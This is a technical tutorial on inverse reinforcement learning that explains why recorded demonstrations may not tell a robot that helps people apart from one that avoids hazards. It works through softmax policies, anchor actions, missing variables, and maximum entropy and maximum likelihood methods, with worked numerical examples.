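# Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning: telling helping from avoiding in demonstrations

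## Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Econometricians study nearly the same problem as IRL under the name of dynamic discrete choice, with workers, shoppers and car owners as the agents. In both fields, different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, so even a complete record of what an agent did may not determine its reward function.

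Suppose a hospital delivery robot reaches a junction. A person has dropped an armful of files in the left corridor, and the right corridor leads to a loading bay full of forklifts. The robot turns left and stops beside the person. An observer may conclude that the robot's reward favours reaching people who need help, but a robot whose reward ignores people and penalises forklifts would make the same turn. The difference matters to a hospital that wants to know whether the robot will come when somebody falls in a hallway with no forklifts nearby.

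### The decision problem

The usual mathematical description of such a case is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (here the junction, the place beside the person, a spot partway down the corridor and the loading bay) and a set of actions (here turning left or right). A transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. If a trolley blocks the left-hand corridor one time in ten and the robot then halts partway, turning left leads to the person with probability 0.9.

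The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a number to each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its size. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write the total that the agent seeks to make large as

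$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that chance may do. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is this average for an agent that starts there. The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

In the corridor example, suppose the reward is 2 for a step spent beside the person and 0 for any other step, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the run ends after the step that follows the turn. Turning left then has the value $0.9\times(0.9\times 2+0.1\times 0)=1.62$, and turning right has the value 0.

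### The softmax policy

An agent that always takes the action of highest value would turn left every single time. That is awkward for anyone who wants to fit the model to data. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that different people in the same observed state typically make different choices, and a model with one best action per state has no way to explain this. Most of the literature therefore assumes a softmax policy, also called a Boltzmann policy, in which better actions are more probable but no action has probability zero:

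$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a')\big)}.$$

The number $\beta$ is the rationality constant. It sets how closely the choices follow the values. With $\beta=1$ the corridor robot turns left about 83% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$ the figure falls to 54%, close to a coin toss, and with $\beta=5$ it rises to 99.97%. As $\beta$ grows without limit the policy approaches that of the strict maximiser, and at $\beta=0$ the values have no influence at all. (Many papers use the inverse of this constant and call it a temperature, a noise scale or an entropy coefficient.)

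An agent that chooses this way now will also choose this way later, and the value of a state has to take that into account. In a softmax model it is

$$V(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big),$$

a smoothed version of the largest $Q$. In the corridor the correction makes no difference, because the robot has no further choice after the turn.

Machine learning researchers read the formula as describing an agent that gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour random, while economists read it as describing an agent that always takes its best action but responds to small private influences that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that, with matching scales, the two readings give the same policy and the same distribution of recorded behaviour, so we cannot tell which is right from any record of states and actions.

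In this formula, the policy depends on the values only through their differences across actions, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) stresses, so raising the value of every action in a state by the same amount does not change behaviour. $\beta$ and $Q$ also enter only as a product, so if all the rewards are doubled and the rationality constant $\beta$ is halved, the robot turns left exactly as often as before. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel decisions, makes the same point about rewards and noise scales. An observer who does not know $\beta$ therefore cannot learn the size of the rewards, only their proportions.

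### Why recover a reward at all

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions produced by an agent, called the demonstrator. The IRL problem is to infer the reward function of an MDP from a set of demonstrations, given the MDP's states, actions, transitions and discount factor. This also requires an assumption about how the demonstrator turns a reward into a policy. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) includes this step in its statement of the problem, which is to infer a reward from a policy that somebody or something computed from that reward. It also compares IRL to the study of revealed preferences in economics and psychology, though work on preferences mostly looks at single decisions and IRL looks at long sequences of them.

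An engineer who only wants a machine to repeat what it has seen could copy the policy without inferring a reward. This is imitation learning, and it doesn't require assuming that the demonstrator pursues any goal well. But a copied policy can fail when the situation changes. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that must learn to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. If it copies the expert, it learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but not what to do at intersections the expert never visited. If it instead infers that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in none of the demonstrations. A copied policy may also be wrong for a robot whose capabilities differ from the expert's. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement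 Learning* (2018) mentions that even a change in the noise of the transitions can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over.

Economists want to infer preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and it has varied little, so the effect of a lower tax could not be estimated from past changes. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what they would do under other taxes. The model predicted that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Such predictions depend entirely on having the right reward, because nobody has yet observed how people behave in the situations being predicted.

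A designer may also want to avoid writing the reward by hand, because it is hard to express in numbers what makes a scrambled egg good or how much time a driver would give up for a quieter road. For route choice, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and Rawat and Rust report that this improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. An approximate reward may be enough for route advice in the same road network. The hospital's question about the fallen person is more demanding, because it concerns a choice that the demonstrations do not contain.

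### Identifiability and observational equivalence

Let $P_r(D)$ be the probability that a demonstrator with reward $r$ produces the data set $D$, under the assumed model of how it chooses. Two rewards $r$ and $r'$ are observationally equivalent when $P_r(D)=P_{r'}(D)$ for every possible data set of the given kind. A reward is identifiable within a set of candidates when no other candidate is observationally equivalent to it, so that unlimited data would determine it. This condition is often too strict, so we say that a reward is identifiable up to certain changes, such as adding a constant, when every equivalent candidate differs from it only by those changes.

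In the corridor, with $\beta=1$ as before, two different rewards lead to the same behaviour. The first is the reward used so far, the person reward, which is 2 beside the person and 0 elsewhere. The second, the turn reward, gives $-0.18$ for turning left at the junction, $-1.80$ for turning right, and 0 for everything afterwards, including standing next to the person. The values of the two turns again differ by 1.62, so the robot again turns left 83% of the time. The turn reward's values for left and right are the logarithms of the two choice probabilities. As Rawat and Rust note, a reward equal to the logarithm of the observed policy always fits a softmax demonstrator perfectly, whatever its true reward was.

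Suppose the hospital rearranges the building so that the files and their owner are down the right-hand corridor, with the same chance of a trolley in the way, and the forklifts work on the left. Under the person reward, the robot now turns right 83% of the time. Under the turn reward, it keeps turning left, into the loading bay. The two rewards were observationally equivalent in the old building but make opposite predictions in the new one. Equivalent rewards generally make different predictions in new environments, although Rawat and Rust add that some of these predictions are the same for every reward in the equivalent set.

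More data make the estimate of the policy more precise but do not resolve this ambiguity. After ten runs past the junction, the probability of a left turn is uncertain by some 12 percentage points, and after ten thousand by less than half a point. Cao and colleagues show that dividing the number of left turns by the number of visits to the junction gives an estimate that converges on the true policy, provided that the demonstrator keeps returning to every state. The same counting recovers the transitions, so with enough runs an observer can learn both the policy and the environment as accurately as they like. But each run has the same probability under the person reward as under the turn reward, so even ten thousand runs leave the odds between them unchanged. Kang attributes this to the model rather than to any particular method, since no estimator can distinguish two rewards from the data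 alone if both give those data the same distribution.

Some failures of identification are harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a demonstrator that always acts optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. It behaves identically in every environment whether four states carry the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1. They call this ambiguity representational and compare it to choosing between dollars and cents. They call the ambiguity experimental when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. The ambiguity between the person reward and the turn reward is experimental.

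### The origin of the problem

The problem of inferring rewards from behaviour predates the term "inverse reinforcement learning". Cao and colleagues trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing an optimal controller. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. In machine learning, Cao and colleagues credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

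Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. In the version that Amin and Singh restate, the reward is a list $R$ with one number per state, $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for an agent that always takes action $a$, and $P_\pi$ is the table for one that follows the policy. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

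$$(P_\pi-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0$$

in every state, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state under the policy. The inequality therefore compares where the policy leads, on average, with where a single departure from it would lead, and requires that the departure never be better.

If the reward is the same number everywhere, all states have the same value and the left side is zero for any policy. Every policy is then optimal, so a constant reward fits the robot that goes to the person, the robot that drives at the forklifts and the robot that spins on the spot. Watching the agent in more environments does not help, because a constant reward fits its behaviour in all of them. Amin and Singh therefore do not require an IRL algorithm to recover the true reward when it is constant. Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for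 the existence of large sets of rewards that fit the behaviour. Their heuristic was to choose a reward that makes the observed policy better than its rivals by as wide a margin as possible. This gives a usable answer, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the method, and the demonstrator's true reward may well have a narrow one.

The constant reward leaves behaviour unchanged only if the agent cannot affect how long the task lasts. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* states this condition for constant shifts in general. If turning left ended the robot's run after one step and turning right ended it after ten, a reward of 1 per step would favour turning right, towards the forklifts, and a reward of $-1$ per step would favour turning left, towards the person.

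Under the softmax assumption, a robot with a constant reward and runs of equal length would turn left half the time, so a long record with 83% left turns rules out a constant reward. The frequency of right turns also shows how much better the left turn is. But both the turn reward and the person reward still fit the record. Cao and colleagues proved that, for a known environment and rationality constant, a softmax policy determines the reward up to one free number per state.

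## How one movement can come from two different rewards

With one free number per state, the same demonstrations can fit a reward for helping somebody or a reward for getting away from something else. A *helper* is a demonstrator that moves toward a person because its reward favours reaching that person. An *avoider* makes the same move because its reward penalises the alternative. The hospital robot could have been either, but that example also involved trolleys, discounting and a second time step, so this section uses a smaller one that is easier to check by hand.

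### A person, a hazard and one step

An agent stands in the middle of three cells. On one side is a person, and on the other a hazard such as a wet floor. The agent steps one way or the other, collects the reward of the cell it enters, and the episode ends. The helper's reward is $+1$ for the person and 0 for the hazard. The avoider's reward is 0 for the person and $-1$ for the hazard. Nothing happens after the step, so the value of each action is simply its reward. With a rationality constant of 1, the probabilities of stepping toward the person are

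$$P_{\text{helper}}=\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0}}=0.731,\qquad P_{\text{avoider}}=\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{-1}}=0.731.$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the avoider's fraction by $e$ gives the helper's fraction, so the two probabilities are exactly equal. Each agent reaches the person in about 731 of 1,000 runs, and no amount of data can distinguish them, as with the two rewards in the corridor.

Under both rewards the person is worth 1 more than the hazard, and every other reward with that gap explains the movement equally well. A reward of $+0.5$ for the person and $-0.5$ for the hazard describes an agent that wants a little to help the person and a little to avoid the hazard. A reward of $-1$ for the person and $-2$ for the hazard describes an agent that dislikes approaching people and dislikes wet floors even more, yet in these runs it moves exactly as the helper does.

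Here the policy fixes only the gap between the two rewards, so their overall level is the one free number in each state. Rawat and Rust note that with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a policy has $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers, while a reward for every action in every state has $|S||A|$. The difference is $|S|$, or one per state.

### Changing the options

The helper and the avoider behave differently when the available options change. In the table, staying put ends the episode with a reward of 0 for both agents, and an empty cell is also worth 0 to both.

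| Options | Helper | Avoider |
|---|---|---|
| person / hazard | 0.731 / 0.269 | 0.731 / 0.269 |
| person / stay / hazard | 0.576 / 0.212 / 0.212 | 0.422 / 0.422 / 0.155 |
| person / empty cell | 0.731 / 0.269 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| empty cell / hazard | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.731 / 0.269 |

An avoider gets the same reward everywhere except at the hazard, so it stays put as often as it visits the person. A helper gets no more reward from staying put than from going to the hazard, and it stays half as often as the avoider. Only this difference in frequency distinguishes the two rewards, because 73.1% of the runs in which the agent moves still end at the person under either one. A typical record of 100 runs by a helper, with 21 stays, is about 23,000 times as probable under the helper's reward as under the avoider's, which is enough to tell them apart.

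What a demonstration reveals about a reward therefore depends on what else the agent could have done. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of a delivery robot that takes two extra steps to get around some mud. Compared with the direct path, the detour implies that the penalty for crossing the mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. It sets no upper limit, so an observer could reasonably expect the robot to take a detour of four extra steps as well. A second demonstration, in which the robot crosses the mud because the detour would take four extra steps, shows that the penalty for the mud is no larger than the penalty for four steps.

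The third option separates the helper from the avoider only because we assumed that staying put is worth 0 to both. An agent with a reward of 0 for the person, $-1$ for the hazard and $-1$ for staying chooses with exactly the helper's probabilities, although it cares nothing for people and only dislikes standing still. Economists call an action whose reward they treat as known an anchor action. Kang describes John Rust's classic study of when to replace bus engines, where the anchor is replacing the engine, at a cost that the model specifies in advance. Kang presents the proof that one known reward per state, together with the transitions and the discount factor, determines all the others, and calls the assumption a normalisation because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor still fits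 the observed behaviour perfectly but its predictions for a changed environment can fail. I think the two views are compatible, but the warning matters more for a hospital that wants predictions.

The last two rows of the table show why the tie matters. With the hazard removed, the helper still goes to the person 73.1% of the time, the avoider does so half the time, by chance, and the agent that dislikes people does so 26.9% of the time. With only the person removed, the helper walks onto the wet floor in half of its runs. Neither guess is the safer one, because a hospital that mistakes an avoider for a helper gets a robot that is indifferent to people on the floor, while the opposite mistake gets it a robot that is indifferent to hazards.

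If the robot will only ever work between that person and that hazard, it doesn't matter which of the two rewards it learns. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that ambiguity about a reward is harmless when every plausible candidate leads to the same outcome in the intended application.

The problem remains without the randomness of the softmax policy. Amin and Singh draw a small maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. The same policy fits two explanations: only $x$ is rewarding, or another square $y$ is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through $y$ whenever a shortest path to $x$ allows it. In a second maze with different walls, the agent's route shows that $y$ has some value. In a third, $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, and the agent goes to $y$ instead,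 which limits how much more $x$ can be worth.

### Ties, missing facts and poor reward families

An analyst may be unable to tell whether a demonstrator was helping because two rewards explain the movement equally well, because the data lack a relevant fact, or because the chosen family of rewards cannot express the difference. These problems need different remedies, but they are easy to confuse because they can produce the same wrong answer.

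Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a person and an empty cell, and the person needs help in half of the runs. The demonstrator's reward is $+1$ for reaching a person who needs help and $-1$ for disturbing one who does not. It approaches 73.1% of the people in need and 26.9% of the others, which comes to 50% overall. If nobody recorded who needed help, the log contains an even split, and the best-fitting reward for reaching the person is 0, so the demonstrator looks indifferent even though it had a definite preference in every run.

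That log fits the true demonstrator and an indifferent one equally well. Adding one more column to the log would distinguish them, but the helper and the avoider remain indistinguishable even when the observer has recorded everything about the situation.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give Treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to the rest, but the data set omits blood pressure. Conventional IRL may then assign Treatment B the higher reward and treat a quarter of the decisions as mistakes. A softmax model with a rationality constant of 1 would put B's advantage at $\log 3\approx 1.10$ for every patient, including those for whom the doctors never chose it. But it is equally possible that the doctors made no mistakes and the data set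 is missing their reason for choosing A. The choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the data collection more.

Benac and colleagues assume the doctors chose well, and compute the smallest amount of hidden information that would make the recorded treatments look optimal. In their experiments, this amount grew in proportion to the information they had removed. An analyst can use it as a warning that a reward inferred from the data may be misleading, but it cannot be used to recover the missing information, and it means little if the doctors did make mistakes.

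Leaving a variable out of the data causes more error when that variable affects both the action and its result. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the car in front slows down, and its deceleration affects both the human driver's action and the gap between the cars. If the deceleration isn't in the log, an analyst will attribute changes in the gap to the driver's action when the other car caused them. Standard IRL may then produce a policy that does worse than the driver, even when the reward depends only on the gap.

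Recording a fact does not help tell two rewards apart if the fact is the same in every run. If the person always needed help, a demonstrator drawn to people in need and one drawn to people in general will produce the same records, even if the records note that the person needed help. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes the same problem in rewards that people write by hand. In its example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold, preferably along dirt paths. The places where she tested it had no lava, so her reward does not mention lava, and the robot later drives into some. The paper proposes that the robot treat the reward as evidence about what Alice wanted in the places she had in mind, and stay uncertain about everything else.

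A robot that learns from demonstrations may be able to ask for more of them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single rationality constant with a separate one for each feature of the reward. A low constant means that the demonstrations were inconsistent on that feature and so give only weak evidence about it. The robot looks for features with too little evidence and requests demonstrations aimed at them.

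Finally, suppose that the log records whether each person needs help, and that this varies, but the analyst fits a reward with a single weight for reaching a person. The best weight is again 0, as a later section shows for linear rewards in general. This time the analyst can see the failure, because the model predicts that the demonstrator approaches half of the people in each group, while the actual rates in the log are 73.1% in one and 26.9% in the other. Adding a feature for a person in need fixes the misfit, which more runs would only confirm.

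*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) treats a bad fit between a demonstration and the robot's candidate rewards as a warning. A person guides a robot arm that is lowering a cup to a table. The candidate rewards combine three features: efficient motion, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. From the demonstration, the robot also estimates how well any combination of these features could explain what the person did. A low estimate suggests that the person cares about something not on the list, though a clumsy demonstration might also fit badly.

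There is no such warning for a tie, because all the tied rewards fit perfectly. Widening the family of rewards can also expose ties that a narrower family hid. In the original example with the person and the hazard, an analyst who fixes the hazard's reward at 0 and fits only the person's will get $+1$ and report a helper. If the analyst instead fixes the person's reward at 0 and fits only the hazard's, the result is $-1$ and the report is of an avoider. Both analyses give a unique answer that fits perfectly, but the reported motive comes from the analyst's choice of family.

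### Helping and avoiding on the road

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built two driving tasks that they describe as opposite problems. In *Driving and Avoiding*, badly injured cats lie in some of the lanes, and the car should avoid them. In *Driving and Rescuing*, elderly people with dementia are trapped in the traffic, and the car rescues them by driving through their positions, which in the simulation takes no time and does no harm.

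The car travels faster than the rest of the traffic and can move one lane left, move one lane right, or go straight. In the avoiding task, five features give the car's lane, and twelve more describe the distances to the nearest car and the nearest cat in the left, current and right lanes. The designers' reward deliberately leaves out cats and elderly people. It subtracts 20 for an action that might cause a collision with another car and adds 0.5 for driving straight. Wu and Lin wanted to supply the missing part from human behaviour, but their "human" drivers were computer-generated. In the avoiding task, these drivers put sparing cats ahead of avoiding collisions, with some randomness added.

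Their method is reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to the designer's reward during training. The car learns with SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while a program compares its policy with the human one. The program gives a penalty for actions that the car favours but humans almost never take, and a bonus for actions that the car neglects but humans nearly always take. The size of the penalty or bonus depends on how far the two policies differ. These additions are meant to change the policy, unlike potential shaping, which leaves it unchanged. Over 150 runs, the shaped car hit far fewer cats than the unshaped one, with no significant difference in collisions. In the rescuing task, it picked up many more people but scored slightly lower on the original reward.

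Wu and Lin did not test IRL on these tasks, so their results are not evidence about whether it can distinguish helping from avoiding. They discuss IRL as an alternative and object that it needs costly demonstrations of the particular task, that those demonstrations may be far from optimal, and that it works poorly for norms that depend on earlier events.

Their own method doesn't need to distinguish helpers from avoiders. Suppose that people in the three-cell example stepped toward the person 95% of the time. With suitable thresholds, the program would reward stepping toward the person if the agent did it too rarely and penalise moving toward the hazard if the agent did it too often, whether those people were helpers or avoiders. This may be all a designer wants in the situations the data cover, but it leaves the people's motive unknown.

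We can still use the tasks to see which of the three problems would affect an IRL method. We ignore the other cars and the bonus for going straight, and consider a single step in which one of the three reachable lanes contains an elderly person or a cat. A driver with a reward of $+1$ for the person's lane enters it with probability 0.576. A driver with a reward of $-1$ for the cat's lane enters it with probability 0.155. The two rewards produce different behavior because avoiding a cat leaves two lanes to choose from, while rescuing a person leaves one. Wu and Lin mention the same asymmetry when they explain why rescuing is harder.

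If only two lanes were open, with an elderly person in one and a cat in the other, a driver that rescues people and ignores cats would be just as likely to steer toward the person as one that avoids cats and ignores people. The two tasks never combine cats and elderly people in this way, and scenes that contain only one of them would show which reward the driver has.

Missing facts are a more realistic danger. If an engineer merged the logs of both tasks and recorded only that "something" lay in a lane, the drivers would seem to steer sometimes toward it and sometimes away from it for no reason. If the engineer used only the rescuing log, the "something" would always be a person, so the inferred reward for driving through it would be positive, and a car with this reward would drive over cats.

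An ordinary linear reward can express the opposite responses in these tasks with two weights, one for the distance to people and one for the distance to cats. A single weight for the distance to the nearest living thing could not express both responses.

Their third task, *Grab a Milk*, is harder in this respect. A robot crosses a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk, and there are 16 babies on the way, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet. The robot's state is only its position. If the same babies cry in every run, a separate reward for each square can describe the right behaviour perfectly, but it will be wrong as soon as a different baby starts to cry. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) later extended this task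 to people whose needs change during the run and, unlike the original work, used IRL.

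## What maximum entropy and maximum likelihood methods fit

So far we have compared how a helper and an avoider with known rewards would behave. Maximum entropy and maximum likelihood IRL instead start from recorded behaviour and infer a reward. Maximum entropy IRL finds the most random behaviour that matches the demonstrations on certain totals, while maximum likelihood IRL finds the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. The two methods are closely related and, in important cases, identical. Both fit a pattern of behaviour and return a reward that produces it, even when other rewards would produce it equally well.

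### Matching feature totals

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe a state, such as the length of a road or its speed limit. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one run. If $f_\tau$ lists the total of each feature along the trajectory and $w$ lists the weights, the total reward is

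$$R(\tau)=w\cdot f_\tau .$$

Suppose a robot has four routes to a ward. One passes a person, one crosses a wet floor, one does both and one does neither. In the log, the robot passes the person in 60% of its runs and crosses the wet floor in 20%, so the demonstrated average is $\tilde f=(0.6,\,0.2)$. All runs start in the same place, and we leave out discounting and set the rationality constant to 1.

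A learner with the same feature averages as the demonstrator will collect the same average reward, whatever the true weights are, because the average reward is $w\cdot\tilde f$. Ziebart and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. A method can therefore imitate well without finding the right weights, as long as the learner stays in the demonstrator's environment.

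Matching the averages does not settle how often the robot takes each route. All three rows below give 60% and 20%.

| | Neither | Person only | Wet floor only | Both | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mixture | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Second mixture | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Most random mixture | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.17 |

The last column gives the entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The first mixture never takes the route with both features, and the second never takes the one with only the wet floor. The two averages don't support either restriction. Ziebart and colleagues therefore choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the averages because, they argue, it adds no further preference.

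### From entropy to a reward

To find this distribution, we maximise the entropy subject to two constraints: the feature averages must match, and the probabilities must sum to 1. The standard technique adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier:

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)+w\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau)f_\tau-\tilde f\Big)+\mu\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau)-1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log P(\tau)-1+w\cdot f_\tau+\mu=0$, and therefore

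$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\,w\cdot f_\tau}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\,w\cdot f_{\tau'}}.$$

The sum $Z$ runs over every feasible trajectory and makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can now read the multipliers $w$, which enforce the match, as reward weights, because one extra unit of total reward makes a trajectory $e\approx2.72$ times as probable. In the example, the weights are $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$ for the person and $\log(0.2/0.8)=-1.39$ for the wet floor.

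In larger problems an algorithm finds the weights by gradient ascent. The average log-probability of the demonstrations, apart from constants, is $w\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(w)$, and its gradient is

$$\tilde f-\sum_\tau P(\tau)f_\tau,$$

the demonstrated features minus the features that the current weights predict. If both weights start at 0, the model takes each route a quarter of the time and so predicts $(0.5,0.5)$. The gradient is then $(0.1,-0.3)$: it raises the person's weight and lowers the wet floor's. It reaches zero when the averages match.

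Listing every trajectory is impossible in a road network with more than 300,000 segments. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the possible end states to get the probability of each action, then forwards to compute the expected number of visits to each state under the model. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) showed that the published version of this procedure only approximates the gradient, and that an exact version learns better rewards.

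### Random transitions

When actions have uncertain results, multiplying the formula for $P(\tau)$ by the transition probabilities describes an agent that seeks out risk, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a variant of their example, a robot can stay where it is, for a reward of 0, or try to cross a patch of ice toward a person. Half of the crossings succeed, for a reward of 2, and the other half end in a fall, for a reward of −100. Staying, crossing successfully and falling then get weights of $1$, $\tfrac12e^{2}=3.69$ and practically 0, so the model predicts a successful crossing in 79% of runs. No policy could achieve that, since even a robot that always tries to cross will succeed only half the time.

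Suppose a helper with these rewards sensibly stays put in every run, and an analyst who knows the penalty for a fall fits only the reward for reaching the person. Under the plain formula, the predicted rate of successful crossings drops below 1% only if that reward is less than $-3.9$, so the analyst would wrongly infer that a helper who declined a reckless rescue avoids people.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by changing which randomness counts. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy includes only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows when it acts:

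$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Maximising it under the same feature constraints gives the softmax policy from the first section, with a rationality constant of 1 and a reward of $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features of one step. This is a second justification for that model. An algorithm can compute the values backwards from the last step. On the ice, crossing has a value of $\tfrac12\times2-\tfrac12\times100=-49$. The model predicts that the robot will practically never cross, so the analyst has no reason to lower the reward for the person.

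The 2010 paper also proves that this policy has the smallest worst-case error in predicting actions among all policies that use only the information available at the time. The proof doesn't establish whether the weights are the demonstrator's own. Gleave and Toyer show that causal entropy and trajectory entropy are equal when transitions are deterministic, so the two methods are equivalent in that case.

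### Maximum likelihood IRL

A more direct approach is to assume a softmax demonstrator from the start and ask which weights make its recorded actions most probable. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis that builds on work she had published as Monica Babeş-Vroman, does this in three steps. The first computes the value of each action under the current weights:

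$$Q_w(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi_w(a'\mid s')\,Q_w(s',a').$$

The inner sum is the average value of the next actions, weighted by how often the agent chooses them. The second step turns the values into a softmax policy $\pi_w$, with a rationality constant $\beta$ of 0.75 in her experiments, and adds up the log-probabilities of all the recorded actions:

$$L(w)=\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\log\pi_w(a\mid s).$$

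The third moves the weights a small way along the gradient of $L$. The algorithm starts from random weights and repeats the steps a fixed number of times. For a single recorded action the gradient is

$$\beta\Big(\nabla Q_w(s,a)-\sum_b\pi_w(b\mid s)\nabla Q_w(s,b)\Big),$$

which compares the action the demonstrator took with the average of the actions it could have taken in that state.

In a problem with one decision, Vroman's formula is the same as maximum entropy IRL, apart from the constant $\beta$. Over several decisions, the two differ in the value they assign to a future state. The causal-entropy value $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ equals the average value of the next actions plus the entropy of the choice among them. Vroman's formula includes only the average, so her demonstrator chooses at random but gets no added value from the entropy of its choices.

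The two methods also agree for longer problems if we put the causal-entropy values into the likelihood instead. Gleave and Toyer prove that, for linear rewards, the gradient of this likelihood has the same direction as the gradient for matching features with maximum causal entropy. With a finite log the match is approximate, because the recorded transitions may differ by chance from the true probabilities. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this version "maximum likelihood IRL". The name therefore covers at least two models of the demonstrator, and readers may need to check which one a paper uses.

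The difference can change the inferred reward. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper shows three equally good paths from A to B. One is separate from the others, which share a first stretch of road and then fork. Maximum entropy IRL gives each path a probability of one third. A model that applies softmax to each choice separately, using the value of the best continuation, gives the separate path a probability of one half and each of the others one quarter. Vroman's averaged values give the same result, because the average of two equal values is no higher than either one.

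If drivers take each path a third of the time, maximum entropy IRL gives all three paths equal reward. To fit the two thirds of drivers who choose the shared road, Vroman's method with $\beta=0.75$ gives that road an extra reward of $\log 2/0.75=0.92$. For the same reason, an agent that often enters a room with many exits could seem to like something in the room.

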